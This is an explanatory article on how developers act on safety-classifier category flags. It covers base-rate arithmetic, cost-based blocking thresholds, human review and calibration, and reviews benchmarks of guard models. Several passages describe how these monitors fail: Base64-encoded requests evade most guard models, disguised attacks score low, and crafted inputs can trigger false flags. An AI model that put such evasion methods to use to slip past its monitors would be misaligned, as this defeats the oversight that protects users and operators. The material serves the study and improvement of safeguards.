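# How AI developers act on safety flags that name a type of danger but not the specific hazard

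## What a category flag tells you and when it justifies action

Companies that run AI chat assistants check requests and answers with safety classifiers. These are models, usually smaller than the one they monitor, that classify content as safe or dangerous. Some companies train their own, and others use a guard model, which is a published safety classifier that developers can run alongside any language model. Many classifiers of both kinds sort content into a short list of dangers, such as violence, self-harm, weapons or computer crime, and output the name of the category, often with a number. This output is a category flag, which identifies the type of danger but not the specific hazard.

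The developer then has to decide how to respond to the flag. Before language models existed, engineers working on pattern recognition, credit-card fraud and network intrusion also had to act on alarms that were usually false and occasionally very important, and their theory applies here almost unchanged.

### One flagged question

Suppose a user asks an assistant why some strains of influenza pass between mammals more easily than others, and a classifier flags the question as biology. The flag does not identify the hazard, since the user may be asking about evolution, vaccine design or the deliberate enhancement of a virus. It does not measure severity, so a question that could at worst make one laboratory worker sick gets the same label as one that could lead to an epidemic. It also does not show the user's intent. Biology is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses, so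 a virology student, a journalist and the rare person who wants a weapon may type much the same words. Finally, the flag does not show what an answer would add to public sources. If the answer is in every university library, a refusal inconveniences the student but does very little to hinder an attacker.

Category lists are short. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers developers a free moderation service with thirteen categories in six families.

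| Family | Categories | What the definitions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | Harassing language towards any target; the same with violence or serious harm |
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | Hate based on race, religion, gender and similar traits; the same with violence or serious harm |
| Illicit | illicit; illicit/violent | Advice on committing illicit acts, such as how to shoplift; the same with references to violence or to getting a weapon |
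| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Promotion or depiction of self-harm; a speaker's own intent; encouragement or instructions |
| Sexual | sexual; sexual/minors | Content meant to arouse; sexual content that includes anyone under 18 |
| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Depictions of death, violence or injury; the same in graphic detail |

For each of the thirteen categories, the service returns a true-or-false mark and a score between 0 and 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. In OpenAI's own example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, although the film puts nobody in danger. The list has no entry for biology, so a request for help with a pathogen would presumably fall under illicit/violent, along with a request for help buying a gun illegally. An assistant's refusal can also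 trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Seven of the thirteen categories work only on text, and an image sent without text scores 0 in all seven, which a developer could mistake for evidence that the image is harmless.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a guide to moderating users' posts with Claude. Its sample list of categories includes Indiscriminate Weapons, defined as content that enables the creation of weapons of mass destruction, but also Conspiracy Theories and Specialized Advice. One example shows how much a flag depends on the wording of the list. Given only the category names, Claude allows a comment that it is a great time to invest in gold, but it flags the comment once the prompt defines Specialized Advice to include guidance on investments. The guide also offers a version with four risk levels, from 0 to 3. The sample prompt instructs the model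 to set the level by its confidence that the message needs moderation, rather than by severity, so a message rated 3 may well be less serious than one rated 1.

Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) object in *SHIELD* that most moderation tools give only a harmful-or-not verdict with a confidence score, and that systems built on them often treat a mild insult and instructions for a dangerous crime alike. SHIELD sorts each input into one or more of 45 categories, each with a severity level and an action, such as blocking the request or steering the answer towards something educational. Results were uneven across five models that read both text and images. The share of attacks that drew a harmful answer fell from 68% to 56% on one LLaVA model and from 71% to 52% on another, barely changed on two Qwen models, and rose from 6% to 12% on a Llama model, though that model also gave far fewer meaningless replies.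 Because the severity level is set for the whole category, two requests in the same category get the same level whatever they ask for.

### From a log entry to a police report

A developer has a range of responses to a flag, which run roughly from the cheap and reversible to the costly and permanent.

| Response | What happens | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The company records the flag and the user gets the normal answer | Some privacy; the company can delete the record |
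| Check again | A more accurate classifier or a person judges the exchange | A delay, computing or staff time |
| Fall back | A different model answers, usually a less capable one | A poorer answer |
| Block | The user gets no answer | A lost answer; the user can rephrase or go elsewhere |
| Review the account | Staff read the user's earlier exchanges | Strangers have read private conversations |
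| Ban | The user loses access | Lost work and access until an appeal succeeds |
| Report | Police or another authority receive the user's details | Possibly an investigation, which the company cannot call off |

Escalation means checking flagged content again with a more accurate method before making the final decision. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and its results determine what a classifier that uses more compute checks. Some companies also offer trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. The same flag may therefore block an unknown user but have no effect on a known vaccine laboratory.

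Companies' advice to outside developers reflects this range. OpenAI mentions filtering content, routing requests for review and intervening with accounts that keep submitting flagged material, and it tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions. Anthropic's guide suggests automatic blocking for high-risk queries and human review for users with many medium-risk ones. Timing also limits the choice. When an application displays an answer word by word, OpenAI's moderation scores arrive only after the whole answer has been generated, so a developer who wants to be able to block it has to hold it back until then.

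### How often a flag is right

In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

In this table, the base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, 1 in 10,000. Recall is the share of harmful content that gets flagged, 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that gets flagged, 0.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 95 out of about 5,095, or 1.9%. If the flag is the only information available, the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is therefore about 1 in 54.

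That is low, but it is about 190 times the odds for a randomly chosen exchange, so the flag is quite informative. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless here because a program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate, while this classifier is 99.5% accurate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to computer security. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what an alarm means. Axelsson gives the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion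 needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

His main conclusion was that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. When he cut detection from 100% to 70%, at the stricter false alarm rate, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%. Similarly, in the example of the million exchanges, raising recall from 95% to 100% lifts precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold lifts it to 16%. A developer who wants more precise flags should therefore work mainly on reducing how often harmless traffic triggers them.

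Axelsson also worried about the people who receive the alarms. He knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would stop trusting a device long before half its alarms were false. He repeats an old piece of security lore that the best time for a burglar to tackle an alarm is during working hours, when guards are used to false ones. A reviewer who reads 5,095 flagged exchanges to find 95 real ones may also stop trusting the flags, a problem that software blocking on every flag does not have.

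One later answer to Axelsson's problem came from operations research. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. The paper analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Anthropic's suggestion of reviewing users who collect many medium-risk flags is somewhat similar.

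### When blocking pays

Low precision does not by itself settle whether to block. Let p be the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless one and L the cost of letting a harmful one through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking does damage only if the exchange was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Allowing does damage only if it was harmful, so its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to:

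p > B / (B + L)

With reliable probabilities, a developer could put the classifier's threshold, the score above which its output triggers an action, at exactly this value.

If one wrongful block counts as one unit of harm, then B = 1. If a missed harm is 1,000 times as bad, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, well below the flag's 1.9%. Blocking every flagged exchange does about 5,000 units of harm and letting them all through does 95,000, so blocking is right even though 98% of the flags are wrong. If a missed harm is only 20 times as bad, the right-hand side is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is above 1.9%. Letting the flagged exchanges through then does 1,900 units of harm, so the same flags no longer justify a block. The two policies do equal harm when L is about 53.

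*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this way of deciding for machine learning in general. Its central point is that it can be best to act as if one thing is true even when another is more probable. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative figures, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance and refusing a fraudster is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud is above 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above 3.8%. The bank can adjust its caution in this way because it knows the amount of every payment, but a developer acting on a category flag has no comparable figure.

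Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, give a more general threshold for medical decisions that includes the value of correct decisions as well as the harm of wrong ones. The additional values make accounting errors easier. Elkan warns that all the entries must be measured from the same baseline, and he shows that the costs supplied with a well-known set of German credit data are not. A developer would make a similar mistake by counting an attack as a gain if it is blocked and a loss if it is missed, which doubles the weight of the harm. Another easy mistake is to set B at or near zero because refused users seldom complain. The threshold then falls to zero as well, and blocking everything comes out as the best policy.

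L is the harder number to set. It depends on how bad the hazard is, how likely the user is to act on the answer, and how much the answer adds to what the user could find elsewhere. The flag doesn't measure any of these, so two companies with identical classifiers can reach opposite policies without either making an arithmetic error. A company may also set its threshold low as a safety margin, deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

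The same calculation works for every other response. If a wrongful report to the police causes a loss of 500 units and a justified one prevents a harm of 1,000, the company should report only when the probability of harm exceeds 500/1,500, or 33%. At those stakes, a flag that is right 1.9% of the time can justify a block but falls far short of justifying a report. A milder response can be worthwhile where a block is not. In the case with L = 20, suppose that fallback to a weaker model causes each harmless user a loss of 0.2 units and removes four-fifths of the harm. Applied to all the flagged exchanges, fallback causes a loss of about 1,000 units through poorer answers and leaves 380 units of harm. The total of 1,380 is lower than the 1,900 for doing nothing and the 5,000 for blocking. The figures for fallback are invented, and the result depends heavily on whether the weaker model withholds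 most of the harmful help.

### What a second look is worth

The developer can also have a reviewer examine a flagged exchange before deciding what to do. Suppose the review costs R and always leads to the correct decision, so R is the only loss. Without a review, the developer chooses the policy with the smaller expected loss, which is either (1 − p) × B or p × L. A perfect review is therefore worthwhile only if R is less than both amounts.

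With L = 1,000, blocking gives the smaller loss, 0.98 units per flagged exchange. With L = 20, allowing does, at 0.37 units. This smaller loss is the value of perfect knowledge, so that value differs by less than a factor of three even though the stakes differ by a factor of fifty. At high stakes the developer would block without a review, so review helps only the users who would have been wrongly blocked. Review is most valuable when blocking and allowing lead to about the same loss, because the developer's best guess is then least useful.

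This is a form of the reject option, which lets a classifier decline doubtful cases and which Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) restate his rule, under which the machine should abstain whenever the expected loss from its best available guess exceeds the penalty for abstaining. They also address the problem that nobody may know how to express that penalty in the same units as the loss from an error. Reviewers' hours and injuries to people, for example, are hard to compare. One solution is to limit the average loss in the cases the machine decides alone, and another is to fix the share of cases it must decide alone. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the machine ranks cases by expected loss and hands over those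 above a cut-off. A company with a fixed number of reviewers can follow this strategy without deciding how to weigh their hours against injuries.

Chow's rule assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A safety classifier would then have different thresholds for, say, self-harm and computer crime, even if the developer thought both equally bad to miss.

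Reviewers make mistakes too, and when the stakes are high, those mistakes can outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose a reviewer misses one real harm in ten and upholds one false flag in twenty. With L = 1,000, the missed harms cost 9,500 units and the upheld false flags cost 250, compared with 5,000 for blocking everything flagged. The review makes matters worse even if it is free. With L = 20, the same reviewer reduces the cost from 1,900 units to 440, so the company could pay up to about 0.29 units for each review. Whether review helps therefore depends heavily on which mistakes the reviewer makes, and a reviewer who frees many wrongly blocked users may still release too many dangerous answers.

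If a second classifier had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 78% of the exchanges that both flagged would be harmful. But independence is a strong assumption. A question about influenza strains that confuses one model may confuse another for the same reason, especially if both learned from similar examples. Elkan describes a related problem in naive Bayesian classifiers. Because they assume that their pieces of evidence are independent, their probabilities come out too close to 0 or 1, although they tend to rank cases correctly. He recommends choosing the threshold by testing on real data instead of trusting the stated probability.

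### What a broad category hides

The calculations so far treated every missed harm as equally severe. Suppose instead that 90 of the 95 correctly flagged harms have a severity of 20 units each and the other five have a severity of 10,000 each. The 90 ordinary harms total 1,800 units and the five grave ones total 50,000, so the five account for about 97% of the expected loss. The average severity is now 545 units, well above the break-even point of 53, so blocking every flagged exchange is justified. But it is justified only because of five of the roughly 5,095 flagged exchanges, and the developer can't tell from the flag which five they are.

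The policy is also extremely sensitive to the number of grave cases, which nobody can measure well. If all 95 harms were ordinary, letting them through would cause 1,900 units of harm, and blocking would be a mistake. If one of the 95 were grave, the total would rise to 11,880, and blocking would be right. A policy that affects 5,000 harmless exchanges therefore depends on whether the flags include a single case that a company may never have seen. Critics who point to absurd refusals and developers who insist on blocking can agree about everything in the logs and still disagree about whether to expect such a case.

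A more specific flag would help a lot. If a finer classifier picked out the five grave harms with only a tenth of the false flags, the developer could block those harms along with about 500 harmless exchanges and let the 90 ordinary harms through. The total loss would be about 2,300 units instead of 5,000, and nine in ten of the users who had been wrongly blocked would get their answers. Recall figures have the same weakness as category flags because they count every harm equally. In the example, a recall of 95% leaves five harms undetected, and those five could do 100 units of damage in total or 50,000.

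Broad labels are easier to get right than specific ones. Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012) demonstrated this with photographs in *Hedging Your Bets*. Their classifier uses a tree of labels, in which a kangaroo is also a mammal, an animal and, at the root, an entity. The probability of a broad label is the sum of the probabilities of all the classes beneath it, so a classifier that splits nearly all its probability between kangaroo and zebra still gives mammal a probability near 1. Each label has a reward based on how informative it is, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible classes minus the base-2 logarithm of the number the label leaves open. "Entity" has a reward of zero because it rules nothing out. The user sets a required accuracy, and the method searches for the balance between reward and accuracy that just meets it.

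On a set of 1,000 kinds of object, a classifier that always had to choose a specific class was right 41.5% of the time. The hedging classifier, which could fall back on broader labels, was required to be 90% accurate. It gave a specific class to 28% of the images, a broader label to 55%, and "entity" to 17%. In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues removed five classes from the training data, including German shepherds and ambulances. An ordinary classifier scores zero on images from those classes because it has no correct label to choose, but theirs found a correct broader label a significant part of the time. That result is the best argument for broad safety categories, because a weapon that nobody thought to put in the training data may still look enough like other weapons to trigger the flag.

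The analogy is imperfect. The hedging classifier gives a broad label when it is unsure, whereas a safety classifier with a fixed list of categories gives one even when the specific hazard is obvious. Deng and colleagues also measured information by counting the classes a label rules out, weighting each equally. In safety work, hazards differ greatly in severity, so a label that separated the few grave ones from everything else would be more useful than one that sorted the minor ones finely. Deng and colleagues' method accepts other measures of reward, so it could be set up to favor labels that isolate grave hazards.

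### Test scores and real traffic

Many classifiers attach a score to the category. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the items scored at 0.9, nine in ten should then prove harmful. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always announces the average rate is perfectly calibrated but helps no one. Researchers have measured the calibration of guard models on test sets, but even a perfect result there would not carry over to live traffic.

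The reason is again the base rate. A random sample of traffic would contain almost nothing harmful, so a test set with enough harmful items to be informative usually contains far more of them than real traffic does. Flores and colleagues note a similar practice in medicine, where developers deliberately train many scoring rules on more balanced data than clinics see. The correction is simple in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not:

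odds in traffic = odds on the test set × (base odds in traffic ÷ base odds on the test set)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on a test set that is half harmful, where the base odds are 1 to 1. In traffic where 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, the base odds are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The share of correct flags falls for the same reason. With the earlier example's recall of 95% and false positive rate of 0.5%, 99.5% of flags are correct on the half-harmful test set, but only 1.9% are correct in the traffic.

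A developer can also run the correction backwards to find the raw score above which a block is justified. With B = 1 and the same two base rates, this cut-off is about 0.91 if a missed harm counts as a loss of 1,000 units, so the item scored at 0.9 falls just below it and is not blocked. The cut-off rises to 0.998 for a loss of 20 units and drops to 0.5 for a loss of 10,000.

Elkan proved the correction for two classes. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) traces the version for any number of classes to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives that version in two lines from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. All of them assume that only the proportions of harmful and harmless items change between the test set and the traffic, while the mix of items within each group stays the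 same.

The 0.09% estimate assumes that the harmless and harmful items in the test set resemble those in real traffic, and either group may not. If the harmless items are mostly tricky questions that resemble dangerous ones, ordinary traffic is easier to classify, and an item that scores 0.9 has a greater than 0.09% chance of being harmful. If the harmful items are blunt requests but real attackers disguise theirs, the test overstates recall, and many real attacks will score low. The base rate is also uncertain, because a company can see which items were flagged but not which were actually harmful. If 1 item in 100,000 is harmful, the 0.09% falls to 0.009%.

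According to Flores and colleagues, a classifier's probabilities need to be correct only near the threshold where the decision changes. A developer who is unsure of the base rate has to check a wider range of scores, but still not every possible score. The developer may also need to repeat the check, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration over time. A cut-off can therefore become wrong even if the users and their questions stay the same.

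## How well guard models label and score danger

Most guard models are free to download, so outside researchers can run them on examples with known labels and count their mistakes. Studies from 2026 have tested whether these models name the right category, whether their confidence matches their accuracy, and whether one model can serve platforms with different rules. Most of the models tested are small, and the private classifiers at large AI companies may do better or worse.

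### Naming the category and finding the evidence

A guard model can correctly judge a request unsafe and still name the wrong danger. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures this error, among other things, using 1,993 requests in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. The unsafe requests came from an existing collection covering nine categories, such as cybersecurity, extremism and data privacy, and ten ways of tricking a model into answering. The safe ones came from real conversations with chatbots. Four small reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, responded to the requests, producing 5,000 sets of request, reasoning and answer. Two of these models had been edited to stop refusing. Three larger models labeled each part by majority vote and copied out the passage that supported the label. People took over when none of the copied passages matched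 the text.

Wu and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Across 18 guard models, the average F1 for telling safe from unsafe was 76% on requests, 71% on answers and 66% on the reasoning in between. Only six of the 18 could be tested on naming the category of danger, because the others do not accept a list of categories from the user. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard name categories from their own lists instead.

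| Guard model | Developer | F1 for safe or unsafe | F1 for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI | 87% | 62% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Alibaba | 88% | 53% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | Alibaba | 88% | 53% |
| Nemotron Guard 8B | NVIDIA | 86% | 27% |
| PolyGuard 8B | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 | 91% | 17% |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 | 84% | 8% |

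PolyGuard 8B was the best of all 18 models at spotting unsafe requests but one of the worst at naming the danger, so a good detection score is little evidence that a model will pick the right category. Part of the gap may come from the test, because its nine categories overlap. A request for a computer virus fits both "Cybersecurity" and "Crimes and Illegal Activities", and a model trained on a different list may pick a different one from the testers. Confusing two categories is harmless if the developer treats them alike. It matters much more if, for example, the developer sends self-harm flags to one team and crime flags to another, and F1 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

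Only four of the 18 models explain their verdicts. Wu and colleagues compared the words in those explanations with the passages that the labelers had copied out. The highest overlap was 15%, for reasoning, and no model exceeded 12% on requests. These scores probably understate what the models noticed. If a 100-word explanation quotes all of a ten-word marked passage, the overlap score is only 18%. The average also includes safe items, where it is unclear which passage shows that nothing is wrong. But the models also made real errors. One correctly flagged an unsafe exchange but failed to identify the unsafe passage in it. OpenAI's model flagged a harmless question about investment products as unqualified financial advice, much as Claude flagged the comment about gold in Anthropic's moderation guide.

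Most of these models do poorly when a request is disguised in a simple way. When requests were written in a code such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, PolyGuard 8B's F1 on requests fell from 91% to 5%, and no guard model scored above 55%. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence of safety when a user has a reason to hide something.

Even a correct category can be vague. Llama Guard 4 uses a standard list from the industry group MLCommons. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a version of that list with a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison Artificial Analysis made in partnership with NVIDIA, lists all 23 of NVIDIA's categories. They include "Needs Caution" and "Other", which give a developer almost no guidance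 on how to respond.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on about 200 items from each of seven public test sets. Roughly half the items were harmful, and each model decided whether to flag each item. Hu measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its own decision, and also asked the general-purpose models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

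The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the decisions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of items in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model makes 60 decisions at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 at 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

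The six general-purpose models were 94% confident on average and right 74% of the time. Their calibration errors on the pooled items ranged from 0.126 to 0.368. The guard models' average errors were lower, between 0.076 and 0.178, but still large for anyone setting a threshold from the raw score. Hu reports that Liu and colleagues had already found overconfidence in nine guard models across twelve test sets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models* (2025).

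A model with a low calibration error can still be a poor moderator. OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest error of the six models, 0.127, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. It was confident on almost every item, including the harmless ones it flagged, so its calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. A developer who saw only its overall error of 0.368 would not learn that nearly all the overconfidence was in false flags.

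Overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a constant chosen using labeled examples. For Mistral-7B the best constant was about 5.7, which turns a score of 99% into about 69%. Scaling cut the six models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It left every decision unchanged because it moves scores toward 50% without changing their order. Hu chose the constants on half the items and checked them on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of harmful and harmless content. Harmful content is much rarer in real traffic, so a developer would still have to correct the scores for the difference.

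Scaling also can't help a developer decide which items to send to human reviewers, because it doesn't change how items rank by confidence. The model has to be less confident when it is wrong. To test this, Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident and measured the errors on the rest.

| Model | Errors on all items | After setting aside the least confident fifth | After setting aside the least confident half |
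|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 21% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 43% | 33% |
| Average | 26% | 21% | 15% |

Every model improved more than it would have if Hu had set items aside at random, though OLMo improved least because many of its errors were made with high confidence. The experiment had no human reviewers, so the 15% error rate covers only the items that the models kept. The models had got about 37% of the other items wrong. If reviewers corrected all of those, the error rate over the whole set would fall from 26% to about 8%, but it would stay at 26% if they made the same mistakes as the models.

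No large service could have people read half its traffic, and setting aside a fifth gains much less. Ranking by confidence also treats every error as equally serious, whereas the rule of Franc and colleagues sends reviewers the cases with the largest expected loss. Even if a model is 95% sure that a question about a pathogen is harmless and only 60% sure that an insult is, a reviewer's time may be better spent on the pathogen question.

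Small changes to the instructions also altered the results of the general-purpose models. In the main test, option A meant "flag" and option B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions in one test set to missing 2%, but its false positive rate on that set rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the policy changed whether a model leaned towards false flags or misses in only 1 of 12 comparisons. A developer who uses a general-purpose model as a moderator should therefore repeat the test after any change to the prompt, even one that leaves the policy unchanged.

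### Catching harm without blocking safe requests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran guard models on 7,232 requests from three public test sets. Some models caught more of the unsafe requests but also blocked more safe ones. The company suggests giving priority to letting safe content through on social platforms and in creative tools, and to catching unsafe content in medicine and child safety. The comparison included NVIDIA's guard models, though Artificial Analysis says it did the work independently.

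Hu's results quantify the same trade-off. The table's last column is recall divided by the false positive rate, which is the factor by which a flag raises the odds that an item is harmful. The figures leave out the one test set of the seven that covers everyday morality, because guard models are not built to judge it.

| Model | False positive rate | Harmful items missed | A flag multiplies the odds of harm by |
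|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 13.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 13.1 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 6.8 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 4.5 |
| Six general-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

The invented classifier in the example of a million exchanges multiplied the odds by 190, far more than any of these. Some of the difference comes from the test items, because one of the sets, XSTest, contains safe requests deliberately phrased to sound dangerous. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each had trained on data that overlaps with one of the test sets. ShieldGemma, from Google, missed half the harmful items partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

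To compare models for a particular use, Hu adds up the expected cost of both kinds of error. With π for the base rate and λ for the number of false flags that are as bad as one miss, the cost per item is:

(1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

If 1% of items are harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false flag, flagging nothing gives a weighted error of 0.100. All six general-purpose models do worse than that. OLMo has the lowest error of the six, at 0.151, even though it misses more than half the harm. Llama Guard 3 does slightly better than flagging nothing, at 0.082, while WildGuard has an error of 0.141 despite catching far more harm. WildGuard does better than Llama Guard 3 only when misses count for more or harmful items are more common.

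The same guard model can also err in opposite directions in different studies. In Hu's test, ShieldGemma 9B rarely flagged safe content but missed half the harmful content. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma flagged safe content much more often than it missed unsafe content. The discrepancy could come from the test items, which differed between the studies, or from the guideline that the tester gives ShieldGemma for judging content. Published error rates are therefore a poor substitute for testing a guard model with the developer's own policy and users.

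Attackers can also raise the false positive rate deliberately. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can alter harmless inputs to trigger false flags. Someone who wants to disrupt a service could therefore exploit its automatic blocking.

### One model for strict and lenient platforms

A children's learning app and a forum for crime novelists may want opposite decisions about the same text. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether one guard model can serve both. They collected 2,000 requests and 2,000 request-answer pairs, and annotators gave each item one of five severity levels: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A strict platform counts only benign items as safe, a moderate one also accepts low severity, and a loose one accepts moderate severity too.

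Qwen3Guard can label content "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", as Abdelnasser and colleagues describe, which seems designed for this problem. Ding and colleagues ran it in a strict setting, which presumably counts controversial items as unsafe, and a loose one, which presumably counts them as safe. They also tried ignoring the labels and using 400 separate examples to choose the best threshold on the model's probability of "unsafe" for each type of platform.

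| F1 on requests | Strict platform | Moderate platform | Loose platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 83% | 71% | 55% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose setting | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, chosen threshold | 83% | 75% | 67% |
| FlexGuard, chosen threshold | 84% | 83% | 78% |

The middle label lets a developer switch settings and get almost the same F1 on strict and loose platforms as with a threshold tuned for each, without any labeled examples. It helps less on a moderate platform, which needs a dividing line somewhere inside the controversial group. It hardly helps on answers, because the loose setting scored higher on all three platforms, including the strict one.

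Qwen3Guard's F1 on requests falls from 83% on the strict platform to 67% on the loose one. Ding and colleagues emphasize this fall as a sign that models like Qwen3Guard cope badly with a change in rules, but some of it occurs because the share of unsafe items drops from half to a quarter, which lowers F1 even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on both platforms would have an F1 of 90% on the strict one and 82% on the loose one. That effect would account for perhaps half of Qwen3Guard's decline, and the rest suggests that its probabilities do not reliably rank severe requests above mild ones.

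One would expect this from a model that learned mainly whether content breaks a rule. Ding and colleagues therefore built their own model, FlexGuard, which gives a category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A larger language model scored the training examples according to written rules, and FlexGuard learned to reproduce those scores. Training on severity seems necessary for a model to score it. When they trained the same base model only on safe and unsafe labels, its average F1 on requests across the three platforms was 64%, compared with 82% for FlexGuard.

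FlexGuard had an advantage on the test because the same team wrote the rules behind both its training scores and the test labels. Those rules are also a limited measure of severity, since they give points for clear intent, for a request for specific steps, and for how much of the text concerns the danger. A request for the latest piracy tools and where to buy them can reach the top level, as can a request for a complete guide to violence. A high score therefore means a request is blatant for its category, and a developer who compared scores across categories would rank some copyright violations as severe as attempted murder.

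### What the test sets leave out

About half the items in most of these tests are harmful. ToxicChat, one of the three sets that Artificial Analysis used, is the closest to real traffic because it contains requests that people typed into a public chatbot demonstration. About 7% of its test items are toxic, but toxic language is far more common than serious attempts to make a weapon. Developers cannot use any of the test sets to learn the base rate of harmful requests on a particular service, or how that rate changes after a news event or a new jailbreak.

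The labels are also open to dispute. Hu had two large language models relabel 25 items from each of six test sets and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the Aegis set, the two models scored 0.68 and 0.61 against the published labels but 0.91 against each other. Either the published labels contain errors or both models apply the same different standard for what is unsafe. Ding and colleagues had people label 1,000 items from scratch and compared the results with the categories and severity scores assigned by three language models. The best model matched the human labels on 70% of requests and 63% of answers, and GPT-5 matched them on about half.

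Disagreements of this size can change which guard model looks best. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard scores 64% in its strict setting and 81% in its loose one, while on the newer Aegis 2.0 set it scores 86% in the strict setting and 82% in the loose one. The order reverses because the two datasets' labelers differed in strictness. Wu and colleagues found that guard models built on Alibaba's Qwen models generally did best, which may reflect real skill. But one of the three labelers was also a Qwen model, and other Qwen models wrote some of the reasoning and answers, so the guard models' similarity to them could have raised their scores.

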